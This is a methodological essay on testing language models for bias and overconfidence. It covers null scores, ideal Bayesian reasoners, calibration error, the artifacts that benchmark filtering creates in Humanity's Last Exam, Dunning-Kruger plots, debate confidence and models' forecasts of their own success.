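One run might give 14 and 11, a difference of 12 percentage points. The next might give 10 and 15, a difference of 20 points. The average score over many runs is about 11 points, although the true difference is zero, because the score is an absolute value and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Only about one run in nine gives a score of exactly zero, and about 3% give a score of 32 points or more.

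In this case the simulation isn't strictly necessary, because the exact average is the number of ways to choose 25 things from 50, divided by 2⁵⁰, which is 0.112. For n samples per condition it is close to

1 / √(πn)

so 100 samples per condition would bring it down to 5.6 points and 400 to 2.8.

Asking more questions doesn't have this effect. If the evaluator asks 100 different questions, 25 times in each style, and averages the 100 absolute differences, an unbiased model will still score about 11 points, though the range of scores will narrow to about 9.5 to 13. An evaluator who compared a score of 11 with zero would find the difference overwhelmingly significant and wrongly conclude that the model is biased.

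The null score also depends on how often the model answers yes. If it answered yes 90% of the time in both styles, the average null score would be only about 7 points. The simulated agent should therefore answer yes about as often as the real model does on each question, or the evaluator will subtract too much.

### Adding noise

The ideal reasoner in the flight task makes no mistakes, but language models usually answer with some randomness. Running the ideal reasoner with added noise shows how much of a score random errors could produce.

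The evaluator should ask the model each question perhaps 20 times, measure how much its answers to the same question vary, and give the agent errors of that size. Such errors can look like underconfidence near the top of the scale, as on the human quizzes.

Measuring the noise also limits how much of a model's score an evaluator can attribute to it. If a model's repeated answers vary by only 5 points, the evaluator can't explain its score by errors of 30 points, the size that Dorst's noisy reasoner needed to match people. But repeating a question misses any error the model makes every time. Rewording the question or asking closely related ones will catch some of these errors.

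Noise in choices needs a different formula. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, a follow-up on the flight task, use an agent that picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility)

With β at zero, the simulated reasoner picks at random, and with a very large β it almost always picks the best option. In between, it makes most of its mistakes when the options are nearly equal. With β = 4 and two options, it chooses the better one 88% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.5, but only 60% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

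The evaluator can check whether a model's mistakes resemble those of a noisy ideal reasoner. When a model trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant made a mistake, it had on average given 52% probability to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. A model trained on the correct answers instead gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes looked less like a noisy ideal reasoner's. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose β = 4 to suit their models, which were more decisive than the assistant. That is fine for their purpose, but an evaluator testing for bias shouldn't tune the noise to the scores under test, because part of the bias would then be counted as noise.

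### Planting a bias

A score within the null range might mean that the model is unbiased or that the test is too weak to detect a bias. To find out which, the evaluator runs the test on an agent with a planted bias of known size.

In the capital-letters example, suppose the agent says yes 50% of the time in one style and 70% in the other. The evaluator uses one question with 25 samples per style and reports a bias if the score is at least 32 points, which an unbiased agent would reach by chance about 3% of the time. The test would detect this agent's 20-point bias in only about 23% of runs, so finding no bias would be very weak evidence that the agent is unbiased. Detecting the bias 80% of the time would take more than 90 samples per style.

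With 100 questions, an evaluator using the same test would almost never miss the bias. The biased agent averages about 21 points, far above the unbiased agent's range of 9.5 to 13.

The planted bias should resemble the one the evaluator is worried about. If capital letters push the answer toward yes on half the questions and toward no on the other half, the average absolute difference will show the bias, but the average signed difference will be near zero. A planted bias that always pushed toward yes would not reveal this weakness of the signed difference.

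Making only part of an agent ideal can also help locate its errors. In the button game that Guiomar and colleagues designed, the faulty button lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the faulty one. The researchers kept the evidence each model gathered but used Bayes' rule to make the final choice. The improvement measures how badly the model interpreted its evidence, and the remaining gap to the near-optimal player measures how badly the model gathered that evidence. Most of the differences between models came from interpretation. Some reasoning models interpreted evidence better than people did, but the best quarter of people were clearly better at deciding which button to press.

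### Coins and urns

A coin with an unknown bias is about the simplest case in which the ideal answer follows from a formula. Suppose that an agent's initial belief about the coin is worth a heads and b tails. After h heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip should be

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

If every bias is equally likely at first, a and b are both 1. The ideal answer after 75 heads in 100 flips is then 76/102, or 74.5%.

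Samanta and colleagues used this formula to test seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction as flips accumulated. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models tended to go too far toward 0% or 100%.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured models' initial beliefs instead of assuming them. They asked models about a coin flip in 50 different wordings before showing them any results, and every model leaned toward heads. They concluded that models depart from the ideal mainly because of these initial beliefs rather than poor updating.

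However, an agent's prediction for the first flip shows what it expects but not how firmly. An agent with a = 7 and b = 3 starts at 70% heads, and so does one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. After three tails in a row, the first should give heads a 54% probability and the second 18%. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know how quickly the model updates its predictions, which is also what the test is supposed to measure.

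Gupta and colleagues found that the formula fitted better if older flips counted for less. Their agent multiplies its running counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. The best value for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.88. At that value the counts never add up to much more than 8 flips, however long the sequence, though the paper describes this kind of discount as slight. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B the best value was 0.31, which limits the counts to a total of about one and a half flips.

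Whether this forgetting is a bias depends on what the model had reason to expect. In these sequences, the coin changed from 75% heads in the first 50 flips to 25% in the last 50. An agent following Bayes' rule would end up estimating about 50% heads if it was certain the coin was fixed, but if it suspected a change, it would discount the early flips and get closer to the true 25%.

The ideal reasoner's answer is harder to dispute when the task uses urns with known contents. Arnold and colleagues used a version of a task from the 1960s, in which someone draws a chip from one of two urns and the participant has to judge which urn it came from. Suppose the red urn has 70% red chips, the blue urn has 30%, and each urn is equally likely. A red chip makes the red urn 70% probable. Then another person draws a chip from the same urn and reports that it is red too. If this person's reports are true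 80% of the time, they will report red 62% of the time when drawing from the red urn and 38% when drawing from the blue one. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the red urn to 79%. If the reports are true only half the time, it stays at 70%.

Nine of the ten model configurations, all but Claude Haiku 4.5, combined this evidence correctly to within rounding, given the reliability they had assigned to the reporter. But the prompt didn't mention that the reports were true 80% of the time, and the models' estimates of that rate varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna often answered 50%, explaining that it knew nothing about the person, while Claude Opus 5 gave one reporter 90% because it had no reason to doubt them. Either estimate can be reasonable, depending on how honest the agent expects strangers to be, so even in an urn problem, part of the ideal answer can depend on an unspecified prior.

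### When nobody knows the prior

Most real tasks are like judging the stranger's reliability. Van Steenkiste and Linzen acknowledge in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that the flight task is unusual because its ideal strategy is easy to compute, while ideal strategies are often hard to compute in real life.

Even for flights, the ideal reasoner needs a different prior when the travelers are real people. The Bayesian Assistant's prior treats a preference for expensive flights as being as likely as a preference for cheap ones, which is correct for the simulated travelers but absurd for people. Gemma 2 9B got 37% right across all simulated travelers, but about 60% when Qiu and colleagues included only travelers with tastes that real people had reported. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from a sensible prior that didn't fit the simulated travelers. But this can't explain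 why Gemma failed to improve over five rounds, or even over 30. Unless its prior gave the traveler's actual preferences zero probability, seeing 30 choices should have made its predictions much better.

An evaluator can sometimes make the prior matter less by supplying more evidence. Arnold and colleagues ran a version of the urn task with 12 rounds in which the models learned after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's trust rose from about 51% to 76%, while Opus's trust started very high and fell. In the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters was below 2 points in four of the five configurations.

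When researchers can't compute an ideal, they use substitutes. Qiu and colleagues trained models on a web shopping task and used their accuracy as a ceiling. Gemma reached 84%, against 54% without the training. This shows what the model can learn to do, but an ideal reasoner might do better. Samanta and colleagues gave models medical cases in which patients exaggerated or played down the same symptoms, and checked whether the judgment of urgency changed. This check requires no prior for the illness, but it assumes that a good reasoner could identify the actual symptoms despite the patient's style.

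### Can someone choose an ideal that excuses anything?

If the evaluator has to choose a prior and a goal, someone determined to defend a model could choose ones that justify its answers. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 times in 100 flips and a model predicts heads on the next flip with 95% confidence. An agent that was certain from the start that every coin lands heads either 5% or 95% of the time should make the same prediction, even though it looks like a clear overreaction to the data.

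Psychologists have had this argument about Bayesian models of the human mind. *The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014) summarizes the main critiques. Jones and Love (2011) complained that these models are poorly constrained, because researchers seldom measure the environment or the mental process. Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that researchers are so free to choose priors, likelihoods and utility functions that the models are often impossible to refute, and that they can tell a "just so" story in which almost any behavior is optimal.

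Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behavior alone doesn't determine its goal. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a planner, which turns the goal into behavior. With the right planner, any goal can produce any behavior. A model that always agrees with the user might value agreement and pursue it perfectly, value the truth but trust users far too much, or hate agreeing but always do the opposite of what it wants. All three would behave identically, so observing them in more situations wouldn't tell them apart.

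Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't solve the problem of inferring its goals. The simplest explanations include useless ones, such as that the agent's only goal is to do whatever it does. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. They conclude that inferring goals from behavior requires some normative assumptions that the behavior can't supply.

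This objection is serious if the evaluator looks at a model's answers and then searches for a goal that makes them rational, but much less so if the goal comes from somewhere else. Developers and users usually know what they want from a model, such as accurate answers or flights that suit the traveler. The evaluator can work out how an agent with that goal would have scored without knowing what the model "really" wants. If the model turns out to value agreement for its own sake, that is a finding about the model and doesn't excuse its answers.

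### Do the safeguards work?

Fixing the ideal before seeing the results stops an evaluator from trying one prior after another until the excess disappears. Dorst's model of misleading evidence lacked this protection. But someone who already knows how models tend to behave on a test can still pick a generous ideal in advance, so writing it down early makes the choice visible without ensuring that it is a good one.

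Taking the inputs from separate data is better. Hahn points out that in many psychological experiments the task sets the priors, or the researchers ask participants for them, which leaves nothing to adjust. She also distinguishes flexible models from vague ones. A flexible model can make many predictions, but once researchers fix its inputs it makes only one, which can be wrong.

Asking a language model for its priors presents two difficulties. The first is that a model may not act on the beliefs it reports. Qiu and colleagues compared the flights that models recommended with the flights that would follow from the models' stated beliefs about a traveler. The two agreed 46% of the time for Gemma 2 9B and 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agreement was no higher for people, at 42%.

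The prior may also be biased. If the evaluator gives the ideal reasoner a model's own lean toward heads, that lean won't appear in the model's excess over the reasoner. This is appropriate for testing whether the model updates well. To test whether its answers are biased, the evaluator should instead take the prior from facts about the world, such as how often coins land heads.

Reporting results for several ideal reasoners shows how much the verdict depends on which one the evaluator chooses. For the coin that landed heads 75 times in 100, an agent that considers every bias equally likely should give the next flip a 74.5% chance of heads. One that strongly expects a nearly fair coin, with a and b both 50, should give it 62.5%. If the model answers 68%, it is too cautious by the first standard and too bold by the second, so the evaluator shouldn't claim either. If it answers 95%, it is too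 bold by both. Someone could still invoke an agent that considers only coins that land heads 5% or 95% of the time, but they would have to defend that prior without mentioning the model's answer, and I doubt anyone could.

Some checks hold for every prior. *When Rituals Fail*, an article about why people keep believing in rituals that don't work, contains a good example. Suppose a ritual succeeds 90% of the time if it is effective and never succeeds otherwise. After one failure, someone who was 99% sure it is effective should still be 91% sure, while someone who was 50% sure should drop to 9%. A strong prior can therefore justify a very small change of mind, but no prior justifies becoming more confident after a failure, and only someone who was already certain should stay exactly as confident as before.

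Another check is to reorder the evidence. If a coin's bias is fixed, three heads followed by two tails should lead to the same belief as two tails followed by three heads, whatever the prior. An agent's present belief must also equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have after the next observation. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models pass such tests only partially and are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. But Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the rounds of the flight task and found no significant change in how often their two trained models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant.

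Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare a model's beliefs with each other. In separate conversations, they measure how probable a model finds two hypotheses before and after seeing the evidence, and how probable it finds the evidence under each hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence should equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Larger models came closer to this. An evaluator who measures the match by a correlation should also check the size of the changes, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect correlation.

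These checks need null scores too, because a model that answers with some randomness will usually give different answers in two orders even if the order has no effect on it. If the evaluator asks a yes-or-no question 25 times in each order and takes the absolute difference between the two yes rates, a perfectly coherent model that says yes half of the time will again score about 11 points on average.

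A model can also pass every coherence check and still be badly wrong. An agent that is certain every coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time will never change that estimate, whatever flips it sees and in whatever order, yet it breaks no rule of probability. The checks also can't determine which goal the agent should have, because they only test beliefs. An evaluator who reports an excess over the null should therefore also state the goal, since an agent with a different goal might have had a different null score.

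## Testing for overconfidence

Evaluators can't observe how much confidence a model's evidence warrants, so they use proxies: confidence on wrong answers, scores on benchmarks that earlier models failed, binned calibration error, and plots of self-assessment against skill. Even a calibrated agent would look overconfident or miscalibrated on each of these, and evaluators can usually calculate by how much in advance.

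### Confidence on wrong answers

A calibrated agent's 60% answers produce four times as many errors as an equal number of 90% answers, so its wrong answers lean toward low confidence. If c is its confidence in an answer, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its average confidence on wrong answers is

(E[c] − E[c²]) / (1 − E[c])

where E[c] is the average of c over all answers and E[c²] is the average of its square. The top line is the average of c × (1 − c), which counts each level of confidence in proportion to the errors it produces. The bottom line is the share of answers that are wrong.

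Suppose the agent's confidence ranges evenly from 50% to 100%, as it might on two-choice questions. Then E[c] is 0.75 and E[c²] is 0.583, so the agent's average confidence is 67% when it is wrong and 78% when it is right. If an evaluator finds that a model with the same spread of confidence also averages 67% when it is wrong, that is not evidence of overconfidence.

Another way to write the formula is m − v / (1 − m), where m is the agent's average confidence and v is the variance of its confidence. An agent that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has the same confidence in all of them, so v is zero and it is as confident when wrong as when right. The better it can tell them apart, the larger v is and the less confident it is when wrong.

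The null score for very high confidence is much smaller, because this agent would make only 4% of its errors with confidence of 90% or more. If a model made a third of its errors with that much confidence, the excess would be large.

An evaluator shouldn't put a real model's stated confidence into the formula, because the formula assumes that the confidence is calibrated. A better method is to group the answers by stated confidence and use each group's hit rate as the agent's confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 35 right, and states 70% in another 50 and gets 25 right. Its average confidence on the 40 wrong answers is 77.5%. A calibrated agent would have 70% confidence in the first group and 50% in the second, and would average 57.5% on the same errors, which is 20 points lower. In this example, the model's average confidence over all 100 answers (80%)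 also exceeds its hit rate (60%) by 20 points, so the evaluator could have found the excess without analyzing the wrong answers separately.

### Questions that earlier models failed

Developers sort some benchmarks this way when they build them. Suppose they give many questions to the agent with confidence between 50% and 100%, and keep only those it gets wrong. A new model then takes the test, and its average confidence on these questions is also 67%. With probability ρ it repeats the agent's error, and otherwise its accuracy matches its confidence. Its overall accuracy will be 0.67 × (1 − ρ), so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will be 0.67ρ. If it repeats 30% of the errors, it will look overconfident by 20 points. If its errors are unrelated to the agent's, there will be no gap.

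The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models failed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met these conditions, and human experts chose the final set from those.

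The exam's developers also asked models to state their confidence, and measured their root-mean-square calibration error. They grouped answers by confidence, squared the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged the squares and took the square root. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 points. The o1 model got 8.0% right with an error of 83 points, and GPT-5, which came out after the exam, got 25.3% right with an error of 50 points. The developers say the low accuracy is partly by design, but they still expect models to be calibrated on these questions.

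The number of questions submitted to the filter limits how much of the calibration error it can explain. A calibrated agent with 90% confidence fails one question in ten, so it would need 130,000 questions to produce 13,000 failures. With only 70,000 questions, a calibrated agent's average confidence on the 13,000 it failed can't have been more than 81%. It would reach 81% only if it stated that confidence every time and solved all the other questions. A calibrated agent that solved half of the submissions could have had a calibration error of at most about 50 points on its failures, and GPT-4o's error of 89 points is well above that. The limit is rough, because some of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

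Nobody has measured ρ for newer models, but comparing models with similar accuracy partly avoids the problem. In November 2026, the best model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. These two models answered the same filtered questions about equally well, so the filter is unlikely to explain the 31-point difference.

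The null score also depends on whether the ideal reasoner knows about the filter. If it recognized that a question came from HLE, it would know that leading models had failed the question, and would lower its confidence. Recent models may well recognize HLE questions, since the exam is public and famous. For those that do, a gap near zero is a fairer reference point than 0.67ρ.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key. Models would hardly ever give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all of these 3,500 questions would pass the filter, making up 27% of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers. An ideal reasoner would answer them correctly and confidently but be marked wrong.

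Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the models' confidence stayed the same, the corrections would reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy by 7 to 10 points, a small part of most calibration errors on the leaderboard.

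In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, its continually corrected edition. According to Scale Labs, it also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Correcting the answer keys reduces the artifact, but replacing easy questions increases it if "easy" means that models were getting them right.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, used a milder filter. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI's models and kept a question if at least one was wrong. Suppose four models each get 75% of questions right, state 75% confidence every time, and make unrelated errors. On the questions that pass this filter, each model's original answers are right 63% of the time, 12 points below its stated confidence. If the filter kept only questions that all four models got wrong, the gap would be 75 points.

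Scale Labs describes high calibration error together with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always made up its answers and stated 0% confidence in them would have a calibration error of zero, while one that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have an error of 100 points.

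### Binned calibration error

Evaluators often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. Michael and colleagues sort a model's answers into 11 bins by stated confidence, with one bin for answers at exactly 100%. They take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Chance alone makes the absolute differences average above zero, even for a calibrated agent, as in the capital-letters example.

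Suppose a bin contains 30 answers, each with 75% confidence, from a calibrated agent. On average 22.5 of them will be right, but the actual number will typically miss this by about 1.9 answers, or 6 percentage points. For n answers with accuracy p, the average miss is close to

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

Adding more bins of 30 answers leaves the score at about 6 points. The score falls to 2 points with 300 answers per bin, and is about 3 points with 30 answers per bin at 95% accuracy.

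The same agent can look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of questions. After cleaning their data, Michael and colleagues had 86 logic questions from a law school admission test and 2,503 true-or-false questions. On the logic questions, a perfectly calibrated agent that spread its answers evenly over eight bins between 20% and 100% would have a measured calibration error of about 10 percentage points. On the true-or-false questions, one that spread its answers evenly over five bins between 50% and 100% would have an error of about 1.4 points.

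Statisticians have proposed several ways to correct for the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma (2019) square the gap in each bin and subtract the amount expected from chance. They estimate that amount as p(1 − p) / (n − 1), where p is the share of correct answers in the bin and n is the number of answers. If 18 of 30 answers with 75% confidence are right, the raw gap is 15 points and the corrected one is about 12. If 24 are right, the raw gap is 5 points, but the correction is larger than the squared gap, so the bin gives no sign of miscalibration. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2022) instead put equal numbers of answers in each bin and use as many bins as they can while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next.

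Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith (2007) had already suggested simulating the whole calibration plot, in work on weather forecasts. Applied to a language model, their method goes as follows:

1. Draw a new sample from the model's stated confidences, allowing repeats.
2. For each one, mark the answer right with exactly the stated probability.
3. Compute the hit rate in each bin.
4. Repeat many times, and draw a "consistency bar" in each bin that covers most of the simulated hit rates.

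Simulating a calibrated agent shows how much its hit rates vary by chance. For 30 answers at 75% confidence, about 97% of the simulated hit rates fall between 60% and 90%, so a model that got 65% right in that bin would not be unusual. With ten bins and bars that each cover 95% of the simulations, a calibrated agent has about a 40% chance of at least one hit rate outside its bar. The bars also assume that answers are independent, so they should be wider if a model's errors come in clusters.

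### Dunning-Kruger plots

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on a test greatly overestimated their scores, while the best performers' estimates were much closer or even slightly too low. They argued that low performers lack the skill to recognize their own mistakes. The usual evidence is a plot that divides people into four groups by score and compares each group's average score with its average estimate.

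Rational people can produce much the same plot if, as in Moore and Healy's model, they combine what they expected to score with an uncertain feeling about how they did. For example, everyone taking a 20-question quiz might correctly expect an average score of 10. If the errors in people's feelings vary as much as the scores do, the best estimate is halfway between 10 and the score the person feels they got. People who scored 4 will then estimate 7 on average, and people who scored 16 will estimate 13. The low scorers look overconfident and the high scorers look modest, although all used the same sensible rule. Grouping people by their estimates would remove the pattern, since those who estimate 7 scored 7 on average.

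If the quiz were harder than it looked and everyone expected an average of 12, the estimates would be 8 and 14. Low scorers would overestimate their scores by 4 points and high scorers would underestimate theirs by only 2, the same lopsided pattern that Kruger and Dunning found.

*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) tests whether this is the whole explanation. It presents two models of a person who combines prior beliefs about their ability with a sense of which answers were right. In the simpler model, everyone has the same probability ε of misjudging whether an answer was right. In the other, ε falls as the person's score rises, which is Kruger and Dunning's explanation in mathematical form. The two models make almost the same predictions for a plot that divides people into four groups, so the researchers needed many people at each score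 to tell them apart.

Replications of two of the original studies had about 3,500 participants each. On the grammar test, participants scored 10.2 out of 20 on average and estimated that they had scored 12.5. On the logic test, they scored 9.5 and estimated 10.9. The data favored the model in which low scorers are worse at judging their own answers, with log Bayes factors of 16.1 for grammar and 26.2 for logic. Statisticians usually treat a log Bayes factor above about 5 as very strong evidence.

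The effect therefore seems real, but it is small. In the best-fitting model for grammar, ε falls from 45% for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For logic it falls from 50% to 35%. Letting ε vary reduced the squared prediction error by only 1% to 2%, so the simpler model already accounted for most of what the plots show. Jansen and colleagues also took people's prior beliefs about how well they would do as given, so their result doesn't show whether those beliefs were justified.

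*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and concluded that they do show the effect. Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did, and models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Ceylon than about Python.

The study didn't compare these patterns with an agent that relies on a prior. A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer would also look most overconfident where it did worst, whatever the reason, which is the hard-easy effect again. Models should probably state lower confidence in Ceylon than in Python, since they are worse at it. Failing to adjust may therefore be a real fault, but it isn't evidence that low skill damages self-assessment.

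The study's statistics are also hard to interpret. For one of its two measures of confidence, the study asks models which of two questions they are more confident about, turns the choices into a ranking, and rescales the ranking from 0 to 1. The result isn't a probability, so comparing it with accuracy means little. For its main correlations, the study defines overestimation as stated confidence minus this relative confidence. The correlation with performance is +0.775, so "overestimation" was higher where models did better, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The study also reports identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 data points, but for six it should be about 0.07.

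The study does not rule out that the effect is "purely statistical". A better test would follow Jansen and colleagues and check whether weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, by more than a shared prior would predict.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) also report a Dunning-Kruger effect in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, but from a different pattern. Five older models answering yes-or-no reasoning questions overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, compared with 4 for people. When GPT-4o and o1 were fully confident, they were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 25 points with each 10-point drop in confidence, so at 90% confidence they did little better than chance.

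Random error can't explain why the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, because it makes accuracy change less than confidence. It had that effect among the human participants, whose accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also changed fewer than 2% of their answers in repeated runs. The pattern looks real, but "Dunning-Kruger effect" is the wrong name for it, because it appears between a model's more and less confident answers rather than between more and less skilled models. It is simpler to say that the models' confidence stayed high and varied little while their accuracy varied widely.

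### A task with a known ideal answer

In LifeEval, the age-at-death task that Michael and colleagues designed, evaluators can calculate how confident a model should be. The model states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The researchers scored models against these probabilities instead of individual deaths, so luck doesn't affect the results. An agent that stated the probabilities in the tables would have a calibration error of zero, however few questions it answered.

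When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. This hard-easy effect can't come from the selection of questions or from lucky and unlucky runs, because the researchers set the difficulty in advance. Random error in the models' reports probably doesn't explain it either. Because reports can't go below zero, random errors around 9.6% could raise the average to 34.2%, but only if their standard deviation were more than 70 points.

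The averages hide a large difference between reasoning and chat models. Five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and had a 54.2% chance of being right, while the six chat models were 66.5% confident and had a 52.8% chance. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points among the reasoning models and 7.3 points among the chat models. It rose by 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The reasoning models may have memorized the life tables in training, but the chat models should still have been less confident, since guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly hard even without a table to consult.

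The study's headline figure, an average of 9 points of overconfidence, is less informative because it depends on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers. With more easy questions, the average could have been zero.

### Debates with one winner

In a contest with exactly one winner, researchers can work out how confident an ideal reasoner would be on average without an answer key. If both debaters are calibrated, their stated chances of winning must average 50% over many debates, because half of all debaters win. This holds even if some debaters are much better than others, or if one side of the motion usually wins.

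Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and privately asked both sides for their chances of winning after each speech. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. An earlier study of human college debaters found an average of 65%. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably determine who had won because their AI judges disagreed, but the two sides' chances should average 50% whoever wins.

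In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Calibrated debaters with different information can both be that confident in at most a third of debates, so Prasad and Nguyen aren't quite right to call this mathematically impossible. Suppose there are 300 debates. In 100, only the first side is confident, and it wins them all. In another 100, only the second side is confident, and it wins them all. In the last 100, both are confident, and each wins 50. Each side then wins 150 of the 200 debates in which it is confident, or 75%. The models were both that confident nearly twice as often as calibrated debaters could be.

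Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. When the models were told only that their opponent was equally capable, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. A good speech can justify more confidence for one debater, but the other's confidence should then fall by the same amount, so the average shouldn't change.

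The prompt asked for a "bet" between 0 and 100 and told models to think of it as dollars, so some may have chosen a stake rather than stated a probability. But models that were told their chance was 50% bet 50 on average, which suggests that their bets were probabilities. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence during a debate to about 3 points.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

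In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate, though most models' forecasts distinguished to some extent between the tasks they would solve and those they would not.

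The tasks all came from one benchmark, so even an ideal reasoner might have misjudged its difficulty. The second experiment gave models a chance to learn by offering them nine tasks in a row and keeping earlier tasks and results in the prompt. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. After eight tasks, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

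An ideal reasoner might also forecast a success rate above 50% after failing half its tasks. Suppose it starts out expecting to solve 70% of such tasks, as firmly as if it had already seen seven successes and three failures. After four more successes and four more failures, its estimate should be 11/18, or 61%. A forecast above 50% therefore doesn't prove bias. GPT-4.1's forecasts are harder to justify because their average hardly changed. Only an agent that was already nearly certain of its success rate should react so little to failing half the time. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned more money. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from the forecasts.

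In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and updated their forecasts after every step. All of them were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. If an ideal reasoner started out too confident, evidence from the work should on average lower its forecasts toward the true success rate, so a rise further above that rate is hard to explain by an overconfident prior. The evidence could still have been misleading, for example if a model's own checks passed but the benchmark's hidden tests failed, but a model with experience of such tasks should have learned to allow for that. The inflated forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents are further evidence of overconfidence.

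### Paired questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use a test whose null score doesn't depend on any prior. They describe a situation, such as someone preparing for an exam, and ask a model for the probability of success. Separately, they ask for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, whatever the model believes about the exam. The score, which they call skew, is

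skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

averaged over 60 situations. Random errors in both directions cancel out because the score keeps its sign, so even a noisy ideal reasoner should average about zero.

All 16 models' scores differed significantly from zero. Fourteen were positive, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) pessimistic. When the prompt stated the relevant probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. The researchers treated answers of exactly 50% as refusals and excluded them, but report that this changed most models' scores by less than half a point.

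The models are clearly inconsistent, but the score can't show that they are optimistic. Rearranging the formula gives P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A model that gives success 65% and failure 50% scores +15, and so does one that gives success 50% and failure 65%. A positive score means a model gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, put both success and failure above 50% on average, and Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflating both rather than as optimism.

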